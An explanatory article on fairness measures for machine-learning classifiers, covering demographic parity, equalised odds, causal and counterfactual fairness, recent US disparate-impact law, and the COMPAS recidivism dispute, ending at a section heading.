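# Fairness measures for machine-learning classifiers, causal and non-causal

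## Classifiers, protected attributes and the tools needed to compare them

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories using recorded information. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, police forces to decide where to patrol, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rule from past cases whose outcomes are known, and the user then applies it to new ones. Those past cases include the results of past discrimination, and even with records free of discrimination, a rule that is accurate on average can work badly for one group of people. Algorithmic fairness is the field that studies this problem. Much of its research concerns fairness measures, which are formal conditions a classifier must meet to count as fair.

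Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, trace conditions similar to today's fairness measures to research on educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s. At that time, Anne Cleary proposed that a test is unbiased if, once a student's score is known, learning the student's group does not improve predictions of the student's later grades. Interest revived strongly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, of racial bias. Researchers have since proposed dozens of conditions, many of them the same few ideas under different names. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", so the terms need defining first.

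### A lending decision

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to decide on loan applications. The features, X, are what the bank knows about an applicant, such as income, credit history and address. The true outcome, or label, Y, is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if they default. The bank cannot see Y in advance, so the classifier predicts it from the features. The prediction, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), is 1 for approve and 0 for refuse. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race or sex on which the decision should not unfairly depend. US law protects race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth, among others. Fairness measures do not determine which attributes to protect. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes that choice as given, whichever definition of fairness is used.

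Most classifiers first compute a score, S, often an estimate of the probability of repayment, and then approve everyone whose score is above a threshold. If refusing a good borrower costs as much as lending to a bad one, a threshold of one half minimises errors, but in lending these costs are rarely equal. Barocas and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a default costs the bank six times what a repaid loan earns. A loan with repayment probability p is then profitable on average only if p is greater than 6 × (1 − p), so the threshold is six sevenths, or about 86%. Two banks with the same score but different costs can therefore treat the same applicant differently.

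The true outcome Y is always what someone recorded, which may differ from what anyone wanted to know. In the Federal Reserve data that Barocas and colleagues use for a case study, a borrower has a bad outcome if he or she was 90 days late on at least one account, or had a new collection-agency account or public record item. "Did not repay" could be defined in other ways. The meaning of "positive" also varies. In the lending example, a positive is a repayment, the outcome the applicant hopes the classifier will predict. Papers on default or reoffending often call the bad outcome positive, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

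Suppose now that 200 people apply, 100 from group a and 100 from group b. In group a, 50 would repay; in group b, 20 would. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the base rates. The classifier approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. A confusion matrix sorts each group by true outcome and by prediction:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
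| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positives) | 10 | 16 |
| Would not repay, refused (true negatives) | 40 | 64 |

The usual rates are all ratios of these counts. The true positive rate, the share of repayers whom the classifier approves, is 80% in both groups (40 of 50 in group a and 16 of 20 in group b). The false positive rate, the share of non-repayers whom it approves, is 20% in both. Accuracy is also the same, with 80 correct decisions per 100 applicants in each group. But the classifier approves 50 people in group a and only 32 in group b. The positive predictive value, the share of approved people who repay, is 80% in group a but 50% in group b, where 16 of the 32 people approved will default.

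People can disagree about which of these gaps is unfair even when their calculations are all correct. A member of group b can point out that her group gets fewer loans. The bank can answer that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups. A third person may object that approved applicants repay at different rates in the two groups, and that a loan that ends in default is bad for the borrower.

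Researchers usually state such comparisons as statements about independence. Two variables are independent, written with the sign ⊥, if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable, written after a vertical bar, if this holds among people who share the same value of that third variable. In the lending population, Ŷ ⊥ A fails because approval rates differ between the groups. Ŷ ⊥ A | Y holds because the group makes no difference to the chance of approval among repayers or among non-repayers. Y ⊥ A | Ŷ fails because the chance of repayment among approved applicants depends on the group. Barocas and colleagues hold that, with some simplification, the dozens of statistical criteria reduce to these three statements.

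### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

An obvious remedy is to hide A from the classifier. Kusner and colleagues call an algorithm fair through unawareness if it does not explicitly use protected attributes to make decisions. Anyone can check this by reading the list of inputs, and a bank that never looks at race cannot apply a different threshold to each race. The approach also fits the strand of US discrimination law concerned with disparate treatment (using a protected attribute to make decisions), as distinct from disparate impact (a neutral-looking process with unequal results).

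However, other features can reveal A. Suppose that 90 of the applicants from group b and 10 from group a live in the north of the city, that everyone else lives in the south, and that within each group, address is unrelated to repayment. In the north 23 of 100 applicants would repay (18 from group b and 5 from group a), and in the south 47 of 100. A classifier trained without A will still use address to predict repayment and give northerners lower scores, so address acts as a rough proxy for A. The lower scores also apply to the ten northerners from group a, half of whom would have repaid.

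These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, note that an address often predicts race with fairly high accuracy. Such features are called proxies. Sharma (2026), an employee of the lender Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as proxies in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Features that are only weakly correlated with a protected attribute can also predict it when combined. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, visits to pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States, far too small to tell anyone's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many such features, which together classify gender well. If a bank deletes A from a large data set, the learning algorithm finds a redundant encoding of it in the remaining features, and the new classifier can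 be essentially the same function as the old one. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls unawareness ineffective for this reason.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) offers a way to detect unequal treatment that isn't apparent from a classifier's list of inputs. An auditor trains a second classifier to predict the protected attribute A from explanations of the first classifier's decisions, which show how much each feature contributed to each decision. If the second classifier predicts A better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently, even when its approval rates are equal.

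Lenders also try to delete the proxies, and Sharma cites earlier research in which institutions kept green, yellow and red lists of variables. But proxies often carry legitimate information. The length of a credit history, for example, is useful to an underwriter and also reveals age. Proxies are also hard to define, because a feature may have little overall correlation with group membership and yet have one value that only members of the group ever take. Fixed cut-offs also miss proxies for small groups. Suppose a bank flags a feature whenever some value of it makes membership 95% certain. That value has to be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it if the group makes up half the population, and about 614 times as common if the group makes up 3%. Sharma proposes using the same ratio for all groups and adjusting the flagged feature instead of deleting it. Tests on synthetic data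 and a public data set support the proposal, but it deals with features one at a time, and a combination of harmless-looking features can still reveal A.

Deleting the protected attribute can even create unfairness where there was none. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that looks only at the colour of the car will overcharge them. An insurer that also knows race can correct the mistake. If the relationships are linear, a regression on colour and race subtracts the part of the preference for red that comes from race, leaving aggression. Barocas and colleagues point out that the right medication sometimes depends on race, where race correlates with underlying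 causal factors. Requiring prescriptions to be unrelated to race can then harm patients.

### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

The red-car argument works because it comes with a causal story, in which aggression causes accidents and race does not. The lending table has no causal story. The same eight counts could arise because employers refuse to hire members of group b, who then fall behind on their payments, or because someone recorded late payments more strictly in group b than in group a. Barocas and colleagues call a criterion observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of the variables. With two groups, two outcomes and two predictions, eight numbers are enough to check any such criterion. This makes observational criteria convenient, but it also means that nobody can use them to tell whether an inequality came from a spiteful decision maker or arose elsewhere.

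A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. If prejudice in hiring explains the low repayment rate in group b, the graph is A → employment → Y. Employment is then a mediator, a variable on the route from cause to effect. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if the treatments are equally effective, patients on the expensive one will do worse, because their earlier state of health affects both the prescription and the recovery. An analyst who wants to measure the whole effect of a cause has to adjust for confounders but not for mediators, because adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect.

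A structural causal model adds equations to the graph. It consists of the observed variables, a set U of unobserved background variables that represent everything else that affects them, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from its direct causes and background variables. Kusner and colleagues sketch such a function for employment, in which a person has a job if she is qualified and either the employer is not prejudiced or she does not belong to the group the employer is prejudiced against. Qualification and prejudice are the background variables.

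An intervention, written do(A = a), sets a variable A to a value a from outside. It replaces the variable's equation in the model with the chosen value and removes the arrows in the graph that point into the variable. This differs from observing that A equals a. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with the barometer on an espresso machine. A low reading is good evidence of low pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing it to zero does not change the pressure.

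Loftus and colleagues put numbers on this difference with a model of three equations. With every coefficient set to 1, it reads:

Z = U_Z

A = Z + U_A

Y = A + Z + U_Y

The background variables are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A is a number here rather than a group, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Z is a confounder because it affects both A and Y.

Among cases where A happens to be 1, the average Y is 1.5. A itself contributes 1. Z contributes the other 0.5, because A is the sum of two equally variable parts and on average half of it comes from Z. Dividing the covariance of A and Y, which is 3, by the variance of A, which is 2, gives the same slope of 1.5. The intervention do(A = 1) removes the second equation, so A no longer depends on Z. The average Z stays at 0 and the average Y is 1. The observed slope of Y on A is therefore 1.5, while the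 effect of changing A by one unit is 1, and a third of the association is due to confounding. In practice, a randomised trial removes that third because the experimenter sets A by chance, independently of Z.

A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as what Y would have been if A had been 0 in a case where Z = 1, A = 1 and Y = 2.5. The calculation has three steps. The first, abduction, infers the background variables from the facts. Y is 0.5 more than A and Z account for, so U_Y must be 0.5. The second, action, replaces the equation for A with A = 0. The third, prediction, runs the remaining equations with this case's background values, which gives Y = 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The intervention do(A = 0) on the whole population would instead give an average Y of 0, because it averages over everyone's background values rather than using those of this case.

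The same steps work in the employment model. A qualified woman from the disfavoured group has no job. According to the equation, this can only happen if the employer is prejudiced. If we change her group but keep her qualifications and the employer's prejudice the same, she has the job.

Kaddour and colleagues arrange these kinds of question on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. Information from a lower rung is generally not enough to answer a question on a higher one. For fairness, lending records alone can answer only the first kind of question, and an experiment can in principle answer the second. Counterfactual questions, the third kind, also require structural equations, which usually rest on assumptions that no data can test.

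### The 2018 review and the measures it compares

Loftus and colleagues argue in their review that any approach to fairness needs causal reasoning. The review covers the main statistical measures (equalised odds, demographic parity, and predictive parity, which they call calibration) and individual fairness. It then introduces causal models and compares several causal definitions, including counterfactual fairness, which the same four researchers had proposed the year before. Their argument starts from the intuition that it is unfair for people to experience different outcomes because of factors outside their control. Race and place of birth are such factors, but they also influence much else in a person's life that may be relevant to a decision, so applying the intuition requires some view of what causes what. The researchers add that analysts who adjust for one variable and not another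 are often already relying on causal assumptions, and that writing these assumptions down opens them to criticism. This second point is hard to dispute. The thesis that any approach to fairness needs causal reasoning is a much larger claim, and the review supports it with examples and argument, without new data. The review does not claim to show that fair predictions will eventually remove the causal routes from A to Y in society at large.

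The table gives the families of measures in plain words, with unawareness included as the baseline.

| Measure | Condition for fairness |
|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | The classifier does not take the protected attribute as an input. |
| Demographic parity | Every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. |
| Equalised odds | People with the same true outcome have the same chance of a positive prediction in every group. |
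| Sufficiency (including calibration and predictive parity) | The same output carries the same chance of a positive outcome in every group. |
| Individual fairness | People who are similar for the task at hand receive similar predictions. |
| Counterfactual fairness | A person's prediction would be no different if only the protected attribute, and whatever it causes, had been different. |
| Path-specific fairness | The protected attribute influences the prediction only through causal routes that people judge acceptable. |

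## Equal selection rates across groups

Demographic parity requires a classifier to give positive predictions to every group at the same rate. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), or Ŷ ⊥ A. Loftus and colleagues call it perhaps the most common non-causal notion of fairness. The bank in the lending example violates demographic parity because it approves 50% of one group and 32% of the other. The condition does not include the true outcome Y, so an auditor can check it using only the decisions and each applicant's group.

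Selection rates are rarely exactly equal in real data, so analysts measure the gap as a difference or a ratio. Subtracting one rate from the other gives 18 percentage points for the bank. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 32/50, or 0.64. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a relaxed version of parity in which the ratio only has to exceed one minus a slack term. The slack is often 0.2, so a ratio above 0.8 passes.

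The ratio of selection rates and the difference between them can give different impressions of the same decisions. If a bank approved 98% of group a and 94% of group b, the ratio of approval rates would be 0.96, which looks close to parity. But the bank would be refusing 2% of group a and 6% of group b, so members of group b would be three times as likely to be refused. The difference is four percentage points whether the analyst counts approvals or refusals.

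### Parity within strata

Conditional statistical parity requires equal rates only among people who share the same value of some accepted factor L, such as income or qualifications. In symbols, Ŷ ⊥ A | L. Suppose that 75 applicants from group a and 30 from group b have steady jobs, and that the bank approves 60% of people with steady jobs and 20% of everyone else. It then approves 45 + 5 = 50 people in group a and 18 + 14 = 32 in group b, exactly as before. Demographic parity fails, but parity conditional on employment holds perfectly. (If L is the true outcome itself, the condition becomes equalised odds.)

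Loftus and colleagues retell the well-known case of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women, a ratio of 0.78. The gap arose because more of the women had applied to the most selective departments. Each department admitted men and women at roughly the same rate, so parity roughly held conditional on department. The researchers who analysed the figures did not think this settled the matter, because upbringing and education had steered women towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded.

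The result therefore depends on who accepts the factor as legitimate and why. If employers refuse to hire members of group b, a bank that compares only applicants with the same employment status will report no gap in approval rates, even though the employers' discrimination produced one across all applicants. Someone has to decide whether the bank should be held responsible for that gap, since this can't be determined from the approval figures.

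### The case for equal rates

The main advantage of demographic parity is that it needs no trusted label. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer doesn't know how rejected candidates would have performed. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, observe that such measures are often useful in practice because nobody can evaluate a classifier's accuracy beforehand.

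Even where labels exist, they may record past discrimination. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police who are more likely to decide, unfairly, that members of a minority have violated parole. A classifier that predicts these recorded violations equally well for every group can satisfy equalised odds or sufficiency and still reproduce the unfairness. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates even if the groups' recorded violation rates differ.

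Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), trace the disagreement to two views of the data. They separate the quality a decision maker cares about, such as reliability with money, from the measurements used to estimate it, such as a credit history. The first view, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements accurately reflect the quality, so a bank may act on any differences in them. The second, which they call "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the underlying quality. Any difference in the measurements must then come from faulty measurement or earlier unequal treatment, and a fair procedure should select from both groups at the same rate.

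Someone who holds the second view will see the base rates of 50% and 20% in the lending example as a sign that something went wrong before anyone applied for a loan. The bank cannot refute or confirm this with its own records, because the reliability of those records is in dispute. The view is most plausible when the label is another person's judgement, such as a manager's rating, and there is independent evidence that those judgements were biased.

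### What lay people choose

Supporters of demographic parity can also appeal to an experiment on public opinion. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each worker answered up to 20 questions. Each question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, sex and true outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. The worker had to say which algorithm was more discriminatory. A program chose each question based on the worker's earlier answers, to find which of four measures best matched that worker's choices: demographic parity, equal overall error rates, equal false negative rates, or equal shares of positive predictions that were wrong.

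Demographic parity matched 80% of the workers in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other measure matched more than 4%, and the remaining workers could not be confidently matched to any of the four measures. The researchers had instead expected workers to match equal false positive or false negative rates for crime, and equal accuracy for medicine.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. In a smaller follow-up, the screen displayed the gap between groups on each measure, so workers did not have to calculate it. Demographic parity then matched the responses of 17 of 20 workers for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer. The workers were also younger and more liberal than the US population. They could see everyone's true outcome and had no reason to doubt it, so their responses give little support to the argument from untrustworthy labels. One typical explanation,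 that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", referred only to predictions. Some workers may have compared predictions simply because that was easiest.

In most later surveys, respondents preferred other measures to demographic parity. Sasaki and colleagues questioned 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States about hiring, an employee award and a student art award. They explained four measures in plain words and kept only the 1,533 respondents who answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly. The most popular choice was equalised odds in China, equal true positive rates in Japan and the United States, and equal numbers selected from each group, regardless of group size, in France. Demographic parity was not the most popular choice in any of the four countries. Only 30% to 40% of respondents chose the same measure in all three scenarios,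 so many of these preferences seem unstable.

Smaller studies also differ in which measures people preferred. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), stakeholders ranked conditional statistical parity, counterfactual fairness and consistency (a form of individual fairness) highest. The survey in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) found that, of six group measures, respondents preferred equal accuracy.

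People's answers also depend on what they believe about the groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most of them with some technical training, to rate systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. Participants preferred a system that was equally accurate for both groups when they knew that separate models for each group performed equally well, or knew nothing about how those models performed. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, participants tended to rate a system that kept the difference as fairer. The study compared accuracy rather than selection rates, so it bears only indirectly on demographic parity. Still, the pattern resembles the division that Friedler and colleagues describe, in which people want equality when they assume the groups are alike and accept a gap when they think it reflects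 a real difference. Together, the surveys show that demographic parity can match the public's idea of fairness when the question is asked in one way, but not that it does so in general.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Disparate impact is a related idea in US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits disparate treatment, and it also covers neutral-looking practices that have unequal results, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991.

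*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) summarises the traditional steps of a disparate-impact case. Workers first show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, and the workers can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Unequal selection rates therefore do not decide a case on their own. Computer scientists often use "disparate impact" more loosely, for any failure of demographic parity.

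The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. A selection rate below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the bank's 200 applicants were applying for jobs, the ratio of 0.64 would be below the threshold, and the employer would have to select 40 people from group b instead of 32 to meet it. This is only a rule of thumb, because a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

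### The law in late 2026

Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against its use. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, the office objected that the guidelines base liability on effects alone and push employers towards race-based decisions. The office would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job, and limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

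Other agencies made similar changes that summer. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that the department gave up its own rule in July and will treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. On July 31, the federal personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations, which NT Lakis expects to have limited practical effect on private employers. The Federal Trade Commission renounced disparate-impact cases in August (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission's reasons were that cases without discriminatory intent exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race.

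The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the official timetable projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

Agencies can stop bringing cases and withdraw their guidance, but Title VII still contains the 1991 provisions, and workers can still sue. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these provisions matter more as employers adopt automated screening, because they let courts examine whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. That question comes after the stage that worries the Office of Legal Counsel, when a statistical gap puts pressure on the employer.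 A court that examined the tool's validity seriously could ease some of that worry, since an employer with a well-validated test has less reason to hire by quota.

New York City requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to disclose differences in selection rates, but not to eliminate them. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, these employers must obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so this law does not stop an employer from using a tool with a published ratio of 0.64.

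EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. It distinguishes direct discrimination from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fair Enough?* that the EU directives on race and sex cover access to goods and services as well as employment, while the directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment. The AI Act of 2024 does not prescribe a fairness measure, but it lets developers process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which removes one obstacle to calculating selection rates.

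### Objections and replies

Equal rates can require a decision maker to treat similar people differently. If scores in group b are lower on average, the bank can approve 50 people from each group only by accepting applicants from group b with scores it would refuse in group a. Two applicants with the same credit history then get different decisions because of their group. Loftus and colleagues point out that the law sometimes prohibits this as disparate treatment. The 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to use different cut-offs for different races or sexes on employment tests. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because using them would have heavily favoured white candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court found the city liable for disparate treatment.

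People who believe that the groups are equal in merit will deny that two applicants from different groups are similar just because they have the same score. If credit records understate the reliability of people in group b, the same score indicates a more reliable borrower in that group than in the other. An employer can also narrow a gap in selection rates without considering anyone's group, by dropping a requirement that has little to do with the job.

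The first reply persuades only some people. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) described algorithms for hiring or bail to 1,193 US residents. Participants of all political leanings approved of an algorithm that treated similar people alike whatever their group. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated an algorithm that favoured historically marginalised groups as highly as the one that treated similar people alike, while conservatives rated it as poorly as one that favoured privileged groups. In the bail experiment, opinions differed between white and non-white participants instead. Telling participants about past injustice made no detectable difference.

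The legal position of voluntary programmes that favour a group is also less certain than before. The EEOC has withdrawn its affirmative action guidelines. AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* explains that such plans have not become illegal, but that employers can no longer rely on the guidelines for protection.

A different objection, from Dwork and colleagues in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), is that a firm can meet the required rate by choosing carelessly in one group. Suppose the bank uses its classifier to pick 50 borrowers from group a, of whom 40 repay, and picks 50 from group b at random, of whom about 10 repay. Demographic parity holds exactly. A hostile firm might choose unqualified people on purpose, so that their failures seem to justify discrimination later. This can also happen without malice if the bank has little data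 on group b and its scores there are inaccurate. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) repeats the objection and presents equal true positive rates as the remedy. That check would detect the random selection, which approves only half of the people in group b who would repay, compared with 80% in group a. But it needs a label that the auditor trusts, and the main attraction of demographic parity was that it didn't need one. The better reply is that equal rates were never meant to be the only requirement, and a bank that loses money on bad loans has its own reason to choose well.

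Unequal base rates remain a problem even when the bank selects carefully. Only 20 of the 100 applicants in group b would repay, so if the bank approves 50 of them, at most 40% will repay, however good its classifier. With its present classifier, about 17 of the 50, or 34%, would repay. The bank already approves 16 of the 20 who would repay, and 18 more approvals drawn at random from the 68 people it refuses would add only about one more, since just 4 of those 68 would repay. A perfect classifier would approve 50 people in group a and 20 in group b, which would violate demographic parity. Unequal base rates also bring parity into conflict with other statistical measures.

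A defender of equal rates can answer that the figure of 20 comes from records that may be biased. If late payments were recorded more strictly in group b, more than 20 people would actually repay, and the ceiling would be higher than 40%. This answer is weaker if the defaults were real and resulted from employers' prejudice. The borrowers may be as reliable as anyone else, but they will still miss payments while employers refuse to hire them, and defaulting will harm them as well as the bank. Equal rates are easier to defend for job interviews, where an unsuitable candidate usually loses little more than a few hours.

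## Equal error rates or equally reliable scores in the COMPAS dispute

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute compared predictions with what defendants went on to do, which demographic parity ignores, and they reached opposite conclusions from the same records. The dispute began in May 2016, when ProPublica's *Machine Bias* accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. The article compared two people arrested for theft in Florida: Brisha Borden, a black teenager with a high risk score, and Vernon Prater, a white man with a more serious record but a low score. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. One pair of defendants proves little, so ProPublica also published a statistical analysis.

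### ProPublica's figures

Most defendants who enter jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a long questionnaire. COMPAS, a product of Northpointe (now Equivant), turns the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched these people to criminal records up to April 1, 2016, by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted defendants as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, so any distortion in who gets arrested affects all the figures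 below.

The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants, with medium and high scores merged into one "higher risk" label that counts as a prediction of reoffending. A false positive is therefore a defendant labelled higher risk who did not reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher risk (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low risk (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
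| Did not reoffend, higher risk (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low risk (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have the higher-risk label. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who did to have the low-risk label. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as positive, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, and the ratio grew.

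ProPublica also fitted a regression that predicted who received a higher-risk label. Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive one than white defendants with the same age, sex, number of earlier offences and later record of reoffending. Because the regression held later reoffending fixed, it was the same comparison with extra controls.

### The replies

Northpointe's reply, by Dieterich and colleagues (2016), compared defendants with the same risk label instead of those with the same outcome. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend. Among those labelled low risk, 35% of black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. On these figures, COMPAS did not exaggerate the risk of black defendants relative to white defendants. The company called the gap in false positive rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased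 scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

ProPublica confused the two kinds of percentage twice in its answers to Northpointe. It wrote that 45% of black higher-risk defendants were misclassified, but 45% is the share of black non-reoffenders who were labeled higher-risk. The share of black higher-risk defendants who did not reoffend is 37%, the figure Northpointe gave. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* then stated that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than black defendants with higher scores, but the table shows rates of 59% for white defendants and 63% for black defendants. ProPublica based this claim on likelihood ratios. A higher-risk label multiplies the odds of reoffending by 2.23 for white defendants and by 1.61 for black defendants, but black defendants start from higher odds, and their odds are still higher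 after the multiplication.

Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They checked for bias as psychologists do with educational tests, by comparing what the same score predicts in each group. Among 5,278 black and white defendants in ProPublica's data, re-arrest rates at each level of risk were fairly close: 29% of white and 35% of black defendants at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. In both groups, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time. Adding race to a regression that already included the score did not significantly improve the prediction of re-arrest.

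Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation, not for defendants awaiting trial. This objection is fair, but it applies as much to the county's practice as to ProPublica's analysis. Their criticism of the error rates is weaker, because their own tables contain the same disparity. The false positive rates were 42% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants when medium and high scores were merged, and 14% and 5% for high scores alone. The scores were also less consistent between the two groups for violent crime, where police re-arrested 47% of high-risk black defendants and 38% of high-risk white defendants.

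In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) identified a mistake in the data that neither side had noticed. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended, which left 998 extra reoffenders in the file. Removing them lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%, and the positive predictive values to 55% for black and 49% for white defendants. ProPublica's main finding still holds because the false positive rates depend only on people who did not reoffend, and so do not change. The re-arrest rates that Flores and colleagues reported are too high, since they used the same file.

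The two sides mostly agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which ones a fair score should make equal across groups. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier cannot in general equalise both the error rates and the reliability of the scores.

### The case for equal error rates

Judges want to know how far to trust a label, but ProPublica's reply to Northpointe argued from the defendant's position. A defendant who will not reoffend has a strong claim to stay free, and that claim does not weaken because other people of the same race reoffend more often. If such defendants have a 45% chance of getting the wrong label in one group and a 23% chance in another, the system's uncertainty does more harm to those in the first group.

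Equalised odds (Ŷ ⊥ A | Y) requires both the true and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced it together with equal opportunity, a weaker condition that applies only to people with the "advantaged" outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. Predictive equality requires only equal false positive rates. It can be the same requirement as equal opportunity, depending on which outcome the analyst calls positive. In a bail decision, the people with a claim to release are those who would not reoffend, so equal opportunity means that they have the same chance of release in every group. If the analyst counts reoffending as the positive outcome, as ProPublica did, this means equal false positive rates.

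Hardt and colleagues give two further arguments for equalised odds. Unlike demographic parity, it always permits a perfect classifier, so it never penalises accuracy as such. It also changes incentives. A bank that only maximises profit may find it not worth the expense to learn which members of a small minority are creditworthy, and so refuse most of them. Under equal opportunity, the bank has to approve the same share of good borrowers in the minority as in the majority. If it can't tell who they are, it loses money on defaults, which makes better data on the minority worth paying for.

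### Adjusting a finished classifier

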